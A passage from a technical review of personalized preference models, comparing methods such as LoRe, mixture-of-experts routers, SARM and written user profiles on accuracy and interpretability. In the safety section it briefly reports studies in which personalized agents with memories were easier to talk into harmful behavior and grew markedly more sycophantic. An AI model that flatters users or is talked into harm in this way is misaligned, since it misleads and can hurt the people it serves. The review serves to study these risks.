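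This is the same kind of sum as in a model with named features, except that the terms have no names. LoRe also requires the weights to be positive or zero and to add up to one. To represent one person who likes lists and another who dislikes them, it therefore needs two opposite basis scores, a restriction that Eldagla and colleagues drop in their version. (They also report that a preprocessing error affected LoRe's published accuracies.)

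The methods differ greatly in how much they store about each person:

| Method | Stored for each user | What an inspector would see |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | A whole network, or an adapter that can have millions of weights | Numbers with no meaning in words |
| P-DPO | Ten vectors, or 40,960 numbers for an 8-billion-weight Llama; with a shared bank, 10 or 100 weights | Ten artificial "words" that no dictionary contains, or weights on such words |
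| Variational preference learning | The user's survey answers, or the bell curve computed from them | Readable answers, an unreadable position, and a spread that shows how uncertain the model is |
| LoRe | One weight per basis score | How much each score counts for this user, but not what it measures |

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) further reduces what must be stored for each user by replacing a complete adapter with a code of eight numbers. That leaves less personal data to protect.

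An inspector could try to work out what LoRe's second basis score measures by collecting the responses that score highest on it and looking for what they share, much as language models are used to label autoencoder features. But nothing in the training makes each score correspond to a single trait. Poddar and colleagues plotted the values of z for their two artificial users and found two clean clusters, but they could tell what each cluster meant only because they had designed the users.

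One advantage of separate models for an audit is that deleting a person's model removes everything the system learned from them, because none of it is stored in shared weights. The same is true for someone who joins a LoRe system after training, because their choices affect only their own weights.

### Gains depend on how much people disagree

Most of these methods were first tested on different data, which made them hard to compare. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight approaches on three datasets, mostly with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. Three of the approaches are an off-the-shelf preference model, a population model, and a separate model for each user. Two more are user embeddings trained with P-DPO's two-part loss, and variational preference learning. The other three are putting a user's ID in the prompt, showing a language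 model three of the user's most relevant past choices, and group preference optimization, which trains a small network across many users to predict a person's choices from a few examples.

The table shows the accuracy of seven of these approaches with the largest training sets. The off-the-shelf model scored 0.51, 0.62 and 0.65 on the three datasets.

| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
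| Who made the choices | GPT-4, following six profiles | eight existing reward models | five human annotators |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% differ from the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often a user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Population model | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Separate model per user | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| User embeddings | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
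| Variational preference learning | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Group preference optimization | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| User ID in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The best method on P-SOUPS beats the population model by 37 points. P-SOUPS consists of opposing profiles, so users' choices largely cancel out in the pooled data and the population model performs near chance. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between a population model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's choices. This gap is as large as it can be on P-SOUPS, because the artificial users never contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues estimate that real people are probably no more than 90% consistent.

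TL;DR is the only one of the three datasets with human choices, and the gains there are small. Adding user embeddings to the population model improves it by four points, while separate models do two points worse than it. The majority's choice matches each annotator's 81–87% of the time, but the population model's does so only 64% of the time, so most of its errors are probably on preferences the annotators share, which a better population model could learn. The five annotators were also the most prolific in the dataset, so most real users would supply far fewer choices to learn from.

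In Personal-LLM, more than half of the average gain from separate models comes from the eighth user, who agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The population model scores 0.35 for this user, worse than guessing, while user embeddings score 0.57 and a separate model scores 0.71. Two of the other seven users do slightly worse with their own model than with the population model. If real populations contain people like the eighth user, average accuracy will understate how much personalization helps them. However, this "user" is a reward model, and none of TL;DR's five annotators resemble it.

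The study also tested methods on users who arrive after training. With 30 choices from a new Personal-LLM user, group preference optimization reached 0.83, against 0.74 for the population model and 0.85 for a separate model trained on the full data. This result is encouraging for methods that infer preferences from a few examples, although group preference optimization failed on P-SOUPS.

A later comparison, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), also had mixed results. A language model wrote one response that met a user's stated criteria and another that avoided them. Variational preference learning scored six to ten points higher than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on questions about lifestyle and society, but a point lower on the arts. All the methods fine-tuned for personalization scored below Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 72–76% without any information about the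 user. It could do this because the preferred responses were also somewhat better in general. Human raters gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Gemini also wrote both responses, which may have helped it tell them apart. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several.

### Safety and reasoning after fitting

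Dong and colleagues also looked for a "personalization tax". They took a preference model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fitted it to each dataset, and retested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. On the safety pairs, a good model scores the safe response higher.

| | Safety, population model | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, population model | Reasoning, separate models |
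|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fitted to P-SOUPS | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Fitted to Personal-LLM | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Fitted to TL;DR | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Fitting individual users lowered safety by ten points and reasoning by seven on P-SOUPS, but lowered neither on TL;DR. The paper concludes that personalization can reduce safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, but these figures don't support attributing the losses to fitting individuals, because the population model lost more than the separate models on both measures in all three datasets. A better explanation is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of choices weakens the effects of earlier training, whoever made the choices. *CSULoRA* (2026) cites research in which even harmless fine-tuning data weakened the safety of chatbots. Separate models may still be harder to manage,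 because a developer can test one population model thoroughly but not a million adapters, and an average over users can hide a few adapters with serious failures.

These are 2025 results on an older, small model, and later safety tests have mostly examined a different design, in which the system stores text about the user and adds it to the prompt. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with harmless memories of a user were easier to talk into harmful behavior than agents without memory, in most of the categories tested. Agents with detailed memories deteriorated more than those with more abstract ones. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models with user profiles and retrieved memories, and found that sycophancy, meaning agreeing too readily with the user's opinions, worsened by 62% on average. Readable text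 about a user can evidently cause such problems too, not just black-box personalization, but neither result shows what fitted adapters or embeddings would do.

### Limits outside the personalized part

Like Kirk and colleagues in *Personalisation within bounds*, Gârbacea wants to limit personalization rather than abandon it. Gârbacea would let tone and format vary freely but require safeguards for value-laden or emotionally charged subjects, including letting users see and correct what the system has learned. Factual accuracy and protection from harm would be the same for everyone. On this view, a developer can enforce these universal limits with a separate component, without understanding the personalized part of the system.

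One way to write this down is to subtract a shared cost from the personal score:

total score = r_u(x, y) − λ·c(x, y)

Here c measures how unsafe a response is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this form with one reward model for all users. It estimates λ from a small calibration set, then applies the penalty as the chatbot generates its answer, without retraining the chatbot.

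With personal scores, one value of λ may not suit everyone. Suppose a λ of 2 takes two points off an unsafe response's score. That reverses the order for a user whose scores put the unsafe response one point ahead of the safe one, but if another user's scores put it five points ahead, it still wins by three. Such differences are likely, because Poddar and colleagues found that learned scores can have very different scales for different users. To make training easier, they replace each score with the average probability that the response beats others in the data. This would also help here, because the probability lies between 0 and 1, so any penalty above 1 would outweigh every user's preference for the unsafe response.

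*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) models each person's choices as a personal reward minus a cost that all users share, with each user tolerating a different amount of that cost. The safety limit that all users agree on is then the most tolerant user's limit. This limit is weak if even one user tolerates a great deal, so a developer would probably want to set it directly.

A filter that blocks unsafe responses outright would avoid the problem of scale. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains preference models to adapt quickly to new users, suggests combining personal scores with such a filter in the form of a shared safety model, but only as a possible approach. There is some evidence that safety training can be done separately. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) puts it into its own plug-in adapter to try to preserve the model's general performance.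 Other methods repair an adapter after training, for example by projecting its weights onto directions associated with safe behavior. These results make the proposal plausible, but they come from models that all users share. The decisive test would be to fit preferences for many individual users, add one fixed safety limit, and check whether it holds for the most unusual users.

Even a limit that always held would cover only what it could recognize in a response. It could block instructions for making a weapon, but a chatbot that has learned to flatter one user, or to give another only religious comfort, may never break a rule in any response. For the middle category of value-laden subjects, Gârbacea wants users to be able to view and correct what the system has inferred, which an embedding does not allow. The position paper therefore argues for fitting each user's preferences with models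 that people can inspect "rather than black-box user embeddings".

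## The case that a preference model can be built to be readable

A preference model may be able to adapt to each user and remain open to inspection without a list of permitted features. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, argue that preference models become opaque because of their training objective. They changed the objective, kept the design and data fixed, and got a model whose parts people could describe. Those parts also adapted better to new preferences.

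The company Guide Labs makes a similar argument about whole language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model whose predictions pass through a layer of human-readable concepts. They found that this layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models get larger. Their model scored within about 10% of the average for similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Wang and colleagues' work addresses individual users' preferences, which this paper did not study.

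### Several scores and a router

A mixture-of-experts preference model has several scoring heads, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt:

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) · r_k(x, y)

Here r_k is the score from expert k, and π_k(x) is that expert's weight for prompt x. The weights are never negative and add up to one. In one of Wang and colleagues' models, one expert received 88% of the weight and another 12% for a question about crushing garlic ten minutes before cooking. LoRe also adds up weighted scores, but it uses the same weights for all of a user's prompts, whereas a router can change them with the subject.

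Each expert is a single layer on top of a frozen three-billion-parameter network that other developers had already trained as a preference model. Only the last step, in which the model combines its scores, can become readable, and everything below the experts remains a black box.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, developed the version that Wang and colleagues build on. Its training minimizes

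−log Σ π_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻))

MiCRo averages the experts' probabilities instead of their scores, so each expert gets its own correction from each pair. It also has a penalty that pushes the router towards equal weights, to prevent one expert from getting most of the weight. Wang and colleagues found that with this penalty or with none, the router gives every expert almost the same weight on every prompt. The experts' scores also correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, so an auditor would learn little from labeling them separately.

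### Three penalties

Wang and colleagues replace MiCRo's penalty with three others. One encourages sparse routing by penalizing the entropy of the weights, −Σ π_k log π_k, divided by its largest possible value. The result is 0 when one expert has all the weight and 1 when all experts have equal weight. With five experts, a weight of 90% on one and 2.5% on each of the others gives 0.29.

The router could minimize this penalty by sending every prompt to the same expert. A balance penalty prevents that by averaging the router's weights over a batch of prompts and rewarding high entropy in the average. Together, the two penalties favour a router that uses few experts on each prompt but all of them across many prompts.

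The last penalty keeps the experts from duplicating each other. For each pair of experts, training computes the correlation between their score gaps, r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻), across a batch, then squares it and averages over all pairs. In single training runs on Reddit data, removing only this penalty cut the share of an expert's top prompts that matched its label from 86% to 43%.

### What the experts specialize in

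The Reddit data came from 16 forums, which the researchers grouped into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model had five experts and was trained without these category labels. After training, the researchers labeled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the most weight. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 test prompts that belong to that category. The researchers also trained models with 20 experts on a large mixed set of preference data, which has no such categories.

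| | Single head | No added penalties | MiCRo | Three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Reddit | 70.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Expert purity, Reddit | – | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Expert's lead in its own category, Reddit | – | −0.4 points | 0.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Accuracy, mixed set | 83.5% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Fidelity of descriptions, mixed set | – | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
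| Expert's lead on its own prompts, mixed set | – | 0.1 points | 0.0 points | 15.1 points |

The lead is an expert's accuracy minus the average accuracy of all experts on the same examples. A sensible floor for purity is about 41%, the share of academic posts in the test set, because an expert that received random prompts would usually be labeled "academic".

The penalties lower population accuracy by 2.7 points on Reddit and 1.0 on the mixed set. The readable model is then about as accurate as a single head, so the penalties remove most of the gain from using several experts.

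Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on Reddit to the router, which often gives the most weight to an expert that isn't the most accurate one for the prompt. In the one run they break down, the expert that received most of the fiction prompts was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional posts, which supports their explanation but weakens the claim that the experts specialize. Much of the 15-point lead on the mixed set probably comes from experts doing badly on prompts the router normally sends to others, since overall accuracy did not rise.

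A language model described each of the 20 experts after reading the 20 prompts that gave that expert the most weight. Some descriptions are specific, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Others overlap, since three experts receive requests for harmful or illegal content. Five human annotators found the groups of prompts significantly more coherent than those from the other two mixture models, but they did not rate the descriptions significantly higher.

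The results also depend on the settings. On the Reddit data, doubling the weight of the balance penalty lowered purity from 86% to 67%, with one run per setting. The researchers recommend starting from settings that work on known data and adjusting them for each new dataset.

### Changing an expert's weight by hand

If an expert's label is right, raising the expert's weight should move the model's preferences toward the label. Wang and colleagues tested this on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Each pair of responses in RPR comes with two criteria that favour opposite responses. For example, one response may be clearer and the other more creative.

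They trained a ten-expert model with the criterion written in each prompt. For each criterion, they picked the expert whose 100 highest-weighted prompts contained it most often. They then removed the criterion from the test prompts, set that expert's weight to 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and scaled the other experts' weights so that the total stayed at 100%.

At full weight, the chosen expert corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the model got wrong without it. Averaged over the four weights, the correction rate was 4.2 points higher than the strongest baseline's, and few correct answers became wrong. Experts picked at random also changed many preferences, so part of the effect comes from having experts that differ. Picking experts by label increased the effect further.

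This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the model. However, the labels came from counting criteria that the model had seen in training, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the 20 experts that a language model had described.

### Fitting a user through the router

To fit a user, Wang and colleagues freeze the experts and update only the router. They use the Hedge algorithm, as Shen and colleagues had done. For each of the user's choices, it computes a target weight for every expert, proportional to

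π_k(x) · p_k^(1/τ)

where p_k is the probability that expert k gave to the chosen response. Suppose two experts start with equal weights and gave the chosen response 80% and 40%. If τ is 1, their targets are 67% and 33%. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.001, which moves practically all the weight to the better expert. The router then trains to produce these targets from the prompt.

In the main test, the models trained on the mixed set were adapted to seven RPR criteria, with 50 choices for each and no criterion in the prompt. With the three penalties, average accuracy rose by 25.8 points, from 46.3% to 72.1%. The same design without them gained 9.6 points and reached 53.5%. Even five choices were enough for a gain of about 14 points.

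The likely reason is that a router cannot give an expert a negative weight. If every expert scores serious answers above funny ones, no mixture of them will score the funny ones higher. Penalizing correlation produces experts that rank answers differently, so the router can choose between them. Readability and adaptability would then have a common cause, as Wang and colleagues argue.

### What the gain consists of

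Each simulated user in this test applies one criterion to every prompt, which is much simpler to learn than a real person's preferences. The test sets are also small, with only 71 to 104 pairs per criterion. On five of the seven criteria, the unadapted models score well below 50% because the simulated user wants the opposite of what most people prefer, so a model could improve greatly just by reversing its choices.

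The reversal column below is simple arithmetic: it takes the single head's accuracy and subtracts it from 100% wherever it is below half.

| Criterion | Single head | Single head, reversed if below 50% | Router fitted, no penalties | Router fitted, three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic creativity | 31.7% | 68.3% | 42.3% | 74.0% |
| User friendliness | 39.3% | 60.7% | 44.2% | 55.1% |
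| Humor | 30.2% | 69.8% | 36.5% | 80.6% |
| Scientific rigor | 76.2% | 76.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Storytelling | 34.2% | 65.8% | 51.7% | 68.8% |
| Creativity | 18.5% | 81.5% | 28.7% | 60.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.9% | 85.9% | 89.2% | 83.6% |
| Average | 45.2% | 72.6% | 53.5% | 72.1% |

A single score with one switch per user, "keep" or "reverse", would have matched the 20 experts on average. Fifty choices would usually be enough to set the switch. The experts outperformed this simpler method in another of the researchers' tests, which used a different network with eight billion parameters. The fitted router reached 80.2%, against a calculated 75.3% for the single score with a switch.

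The advantage over opaque experts also depends on the training data. When the researchers trained on choices from LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, the fitted router reached 79.2% with the penalties and 78.7% without them. HyRe, which reweights an ensemble of 20 preference models, reached 80.0%. The model with penalties still gained the most, but it started from a lower population accuracy on LMArena, 60.2% compared with 64.6% for a single head.

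Stating the criterion in words works better than either approach, but only helps if the user can say what they want. When Shen and colleagues put the criterion in the prompt, a single head they had trained on the same kind of mixed data averaged 79% on these seven criteria without any choices from the user.

The test closest to real users is on PersonalLLM, where each of five simulated users is a weighted blend of ten existing preference models. Fitting the router raised accuracy by 2.5 points with the penalties, and lowered it by 0.7 without them and by 0.9 for MiCRo. But most of the gain made up for a worse start:

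| PersonalLLM | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Three penalties | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| No added penalties | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| MiCRo | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| HyRe | 93.5% | 93.7% |

The pairs were also easy, since each compared a user's top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses. Another experiment used the adapted models to train a chatbot for creativity or scientific rigor. In comparisons scored by a language model, the resulting chatbot beat one trained with an unadapted model by 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and 52.0% to 44.5% on rigor. With 200 prompts, gaps of that size could easily arise by chance.

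Wang and colleagues compared only methods that adjust a router or the weights on a fixed set of scores. They never fine-tuned a model or an adapter for an individual user. Their results therefore support the claim that readable experts adapt better than entangled ones of the same design, but don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing readable experts over the separate models and embeddings that Dong and colleagues tested. In addition, none of the users whose preferences the router learned were real people.

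### Knowing what an expert receives and what it rewards

The router's only input is the prompt, so a description based on its weights can only identify which prompts an expert receives. One expert's description is "requests assistance with illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities". An auditor who found that a user's router had shifted towards this expert would want to know whether the expert scores refusals or compliance higher, but couldn't tell from the description.

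The shifts in expert weights can be hard to interpret. When the researchers adapted the router to "innovativeness", the expert for questions containing "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise" gained the most weight. They call the match plausible, but few auditors would infer from it that the user likes innovative answers. In addition, the part that differs between users is a small neural network, so an auditor can read the weights it produces on test prompts but not the network itself.

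Two months later, the same team took up this problem in *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). They removed each expert in turn and checked the examples on which it had the most weight. The model's choice changed in only 0.6% of these cases on the mixed set and 2.2% on Reddit. Most of these experts evidently had little individual influence, even on the prompts that defined them. One likely cause is that several experts receive nearly the same prompts, so when one is removed, the others can take over.

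Each expert has more influence when there are fewer of them. On Reddit, removing an expert changed 27% of choices with five experts, 11% with ten and 1% with 20. But in the team's earlier tests on the mixed set, descriptions became more accurate as the number of experts rose to 30, so a developer may have to accept less accurate descriptions to get more influential experts.

Their proposed solution is to describe experts by what they contribute to a choice:

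c_k = π_k(x) · (r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻))

An expert with 90% of the weight and a score gap of 0.1 contributes 0.09. One with 30% of the weight and a gap of 2 contributes 0.6, so it affects the outcome more despite its lower weight. The three penalties apply to the size of these contributions. A language model then reads the ten pairs on which an expert contributes most and describes how the responses differ.

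The new descriptions do specify what an expert rewards, such as "Correction of false premises rather than accepting them" or "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies". Fidelity rose from 0.26 to 0.36 on the mixed set and from 0.34 to 0.42 on Reddit, while accuracy fell by one to two points. Removing an expert now changed 7.2% of its top choices on Reddit but still only 1.3% on the mixed set, where three of the 20 experts received the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints".

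Wang and colleagues did not fit these newer models to any users. The large personalization gain came from the version that describes only prompts, and nobody has shown a similar gain for the version that describes responses.

### A sparse autoencoder inside the preference model

Another way to build in readability is to make the score a sum of autoencoder features. To build a model of this kind, called SARM, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal state at the end of each sentence of ordinary web text, then inserts it halfway up the network and discards the layers above. The score is a weighted sum of the active features, as in Movva and colleagues' method, but here the features are part of the network that scores each response. The sum is also much longer, with up to 144 active features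 per response in SARM's smaller version, compared with about four per pair in Movva and colleagues' method, so checking a score by hand would be tedious.

GPT-4o described the features from passages that activate them. A feature for "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one for "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight. The names can be imprecise. For example, the passages behind "Ethical considerations" include a polite offer to answer further questions. When the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature in a steering test, scores for safe answers to safety prompts rose and other scores barely changed.

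On RewardBench 2, a later version of the test that Dong and colleagues used, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model with nearly twice as many parameters and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. The smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the largest model's score to 68.4, so the trained features helped with prediction.

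This is the best published result for the view that readability need not reduce accuracy, but it may not hold on other data. When Wang and colleagues trained SARM on their mixed set, it reached 75.7%, eight points below a single head, and its descriptions had a fidelity of only 0.09. They suspect the cause is a mismatch between the web text that shaped the features and the preferences the model must predict. SARM's developers acknowledge that its features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

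SARM was not originally fitted to individual users. Wang and colleagues fitted it using 50 choices per RPR criterion, and it gained 15.3 points to reach 64.1%, second only to their own model. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects 256 autoencoder directions and trains only a small network on top, which needs less than 1% of the usual trainable parameters. But the network mixes the directions, so the score is no longer a simple sum that someone can check term by term.

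Developers can choose the concepts first instead of naming features afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) trains a model to predict concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, then bases its preferences on them. Labeling those concepts in the training data is expensive, so the method selects the labels expected to be most informative. Choosing the concepts first also brings back the limitation of handwritten lists.

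## The case for written user profiles

A written profile consists only of sentences that a general language model reads before it judges two responses, whereas a named feature or a labeled expert is still a number with a description attached. Supporters think that users can read, correct and delete such a profile without retraining anything, and that it can express tastes that no list of features includes.

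Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, argue that a profile serves the same purpose as a user embedding but is far easier to interpret. Profiles are also portable, because one model can write a profile for another to use, even a commercial model whose weights outsiders can't change. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that users could edit their profiles or remove parts of them, although they did not test this.

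Users could also write the profile themselves, but because people can't fully describe what they like, most methods infer it from past choices.

### From choices to a profile

A recorded choice doesn't include its reason, so a model that writes a user's profile has to guess the reason. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models describe a person who would prefer the chosen response in a pair, and then one who would prefer the rejected response. When the best open model wrote the descriptions, GPT-4o could identify which response each was meant to explain 91% of the time, and descriptions for rejected responses did only six points worse than those for chosen ones. A plausible profile is therefore weak evidence of a user's real reasons, since a model could have written an almost equally convincing one for the opposite choice.

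SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method, tests its guesses on further choices by the same user:

1. A language model reads a prompt and two responses, explains which one the user might prefer, and makes a prediction. The system discards explanations that led to wrong predictions. It does this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices held back for checking.
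2. The language model writes a profile, called a persona, from the surviving explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system repeats the first step to pick the most informative past choices. The judge then sees these examples along with the persona.

The check in the first step is limited because each user provides few choices, often between five and 15. If the system holds back five of them, a set of explanations with no predictive value has a 1 in 32 chance of predicting all five correctly, and the best of ten such sets has about a 27% chance of doing so.

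Another approach trains the model that writes the profile. In *RLPF*, an early version of this idea, *RLPF* (2024), the training rewards a summary if a frozen language model can predict the user's next activity from it. Nam and colleagues' method, PLUS, also trains the preference model that reads the summary. If z is the summary and the user chose response A over response B, the summarizer's reward is

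log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

This is the log probability that the preference model gave to the user's actual choice. Training alternates between improving the summaries and improving how the preference model uses them.

PLUS, which describes users in text, handled unfamiliar preferences better than an embedding method did. In one experiment, several methods trained on artificial users who preferred to talk about either cats or dogs were tested on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS was right 94% of the time, while variational preference learning, which represents each user as a vector, was right 45% of the time. A language model can already interpret the word "rabbits", but a vector trained only on cats and dogs may have no useful way to represent rabbits. The preference in this test was much more obvious than most real ones.

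### New criteria for every prompt

One fixed profile may not suit every situation. A person might want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore have the judge write a new analysis for each prompt. The judge reads three of the user's past choices, infers a persona for the current situation, turns it into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them.

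The paper gives two of these analyses for the same user:

| Criterion | "Can you recommend music?" | "Are people really responsible for their immoral actions?" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Fluency and clarity | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity and depth | 10 | – |
| Breadth of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical engagement | – | 15 |
| Values and openness | 10 | 5 |
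| Safety | 5 | 5 |

Training has three stages. The model first imitates analyses written by OpenAI's o3, after the researchers have filtered them. It then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correctness

Another language model scores coverage from 0 to 1, based on how well the analysis reflects the user's explicit preferences. The user provides some of these preferences, and a model infers the others. Correctness is 1 if the chosen response gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. An analysis with a coverage of 0.8 earns 1.4 if it ranks the responses correctly and 0.4 if it doesn't. The final stage adds more difficult pairs and rewards only correctness.

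Since any one analysis may misread the user, P-GenRM can also spend more computation when it judges. It writes m analyses for the user and n more from the preferences of similar users, then adds the two averages:

score = (1/m) Σ scores from the user's own analyses + (1/n) Σ scores from similar users' analyses

To find similar users, the system turns each analysis into an embedding and assigns the user to one of 50 clusters. The best setting uses 16 of the user's own analyses and eight from similar users. It raises accuracy from 72.7% to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 68.1% on PRISM.

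This addition makes the system harder to audit. The two averages count equally, so half of the score comes from other people's preferences, which the user can't correct. But the developer could leave out other people's preferences while losing almost no accuracy. With 32 analyses of the user's own preferences and none from anyone else, P-GenRM reached 75.6% and 67.7% accuracy.

Similar evidence supports adapting the text to each prompt when a model writes answers. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write readable advice for a larger one. On constructed preferences, this method achieved 85–100% of the possible reward, compared with 40–60% for a single optimized prompt.

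### Accuracy on the same users

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark from the Chatbot Arena and PRISM datasets. They kept only users with at least five choices, questions that seemed suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five language-model judges often disagreed. The table gives accuracy in percent for methods built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two columns show Ryan and colleagues' results with 95% confidence intervals. The last two show results from the P-GenRM paper with standard errors over five runs; 95% intervals would be nearly three times as wide as the ranges shown.

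| Method | Arena, 95% interval | PRISM, 95% interval | Arena, standard error | PRISM, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 2.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
| Running list of notes on the user | 58.1 ± 4.1 | 54.2 ± 1.2 | – | – |
| SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 | 61.1 ± 2.0 | 54.7 ± 0.9 |
| P-GenRM's method, prompting only | – | – | 62.2 ± 1.4 | 58.3 ± 0.5 |
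| Group preference optimization | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 56.5 ± 1.2 | 57.9 ± 2.2 | 57.3 ± 1.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.2 ± 1.8 | 58.1 ± 2.6 | 58.3 ± 0.7 |
| PAL, which mixes typical users | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 57.3 ± 2.5 | 56.7 ± 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned population model | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned with SynthesizeMe text | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 62.7 ± 1.7 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 62.8 ± 0.9 |
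| P-GenRM, one analysis | – | – | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 65.3 ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 similar | – | – | 75.9 ± 1.7 | 68.1 ± 0.7 |

A fine-tuned model that treats everyone alike beats all the profile methods that rely on prompting, as well as all three earlier personalized models. The comparison favours it in two ways. It trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, including people who made too few choices for the personalized methods. The filter also selected pairs on which language-model judges disagree, which pushes untrained judges towards 50% accuracy. Still, adding SynthesizeMe's text to the fine-tuned model made no reliable difference, so the profiles gave it little it could use.

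P-GenRM's single analysis beats the population model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, or about 2 and 2.5 standard errors of the difference. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the leads are 2.3 and 2.8 points. These gains reflect both personalization and better training in how to judge. In the closest thing to a control, a run that used only the eight similar users' preferences and none of the user's own, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so information about the individual does seem to matter. Three past choices were enough on Chatbot Arena, where accuracy rose from 60% with one to 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth did not help.

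PLUS gained less on PRISM, where it predicted known users' choices in new conversations 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for its population model and 60.4% for variational preference learning. All the personalized models, including PLUS, did poorly on new users. In *PRISM-X*, putting a profile in the prompt also did poorly when real users judged the results.

The improvement may come from users' past choices rather than the persona. With the 70-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues' judge scored 56.7% with no information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with past choices as examples, whether or not the persona was included. The pattern on PRISM was similar. Users can read these examples, but they can't tell from them what the judge inferred.

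Text that users write can be as useful as text that a model infers. In a preliminary test on a sample of PRISM, o3 was right 62.4% of the time without user information, 64.0% when it first inferred a persona, and 64.2% when it read the user's own description of how an AI should behave. Combining both with the user's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity gave 66.2%. Information supplied by users also makes profile methods harder to compare. P-GenRM's prompt includes users' stated wishes and ratings, which are available in PRISM but not in Chatbot Arena. With o3 as the judge, P-GenRM beat SynthesizeMe by 5.4 points on PRISM but only 1.4 on Chatbot Arena, so some of the larger lead may come from the extra information.

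### Supplying the profile or withholding it

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's raw history to the prompt made off-the-shelf preference models less accurate. Each history consisted of ten relevant past questions, with the user's explanations of what they wanted to know. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the history into criteria for the current question. With these criteria, accuracy returned to its earlier level and often exceeded it.

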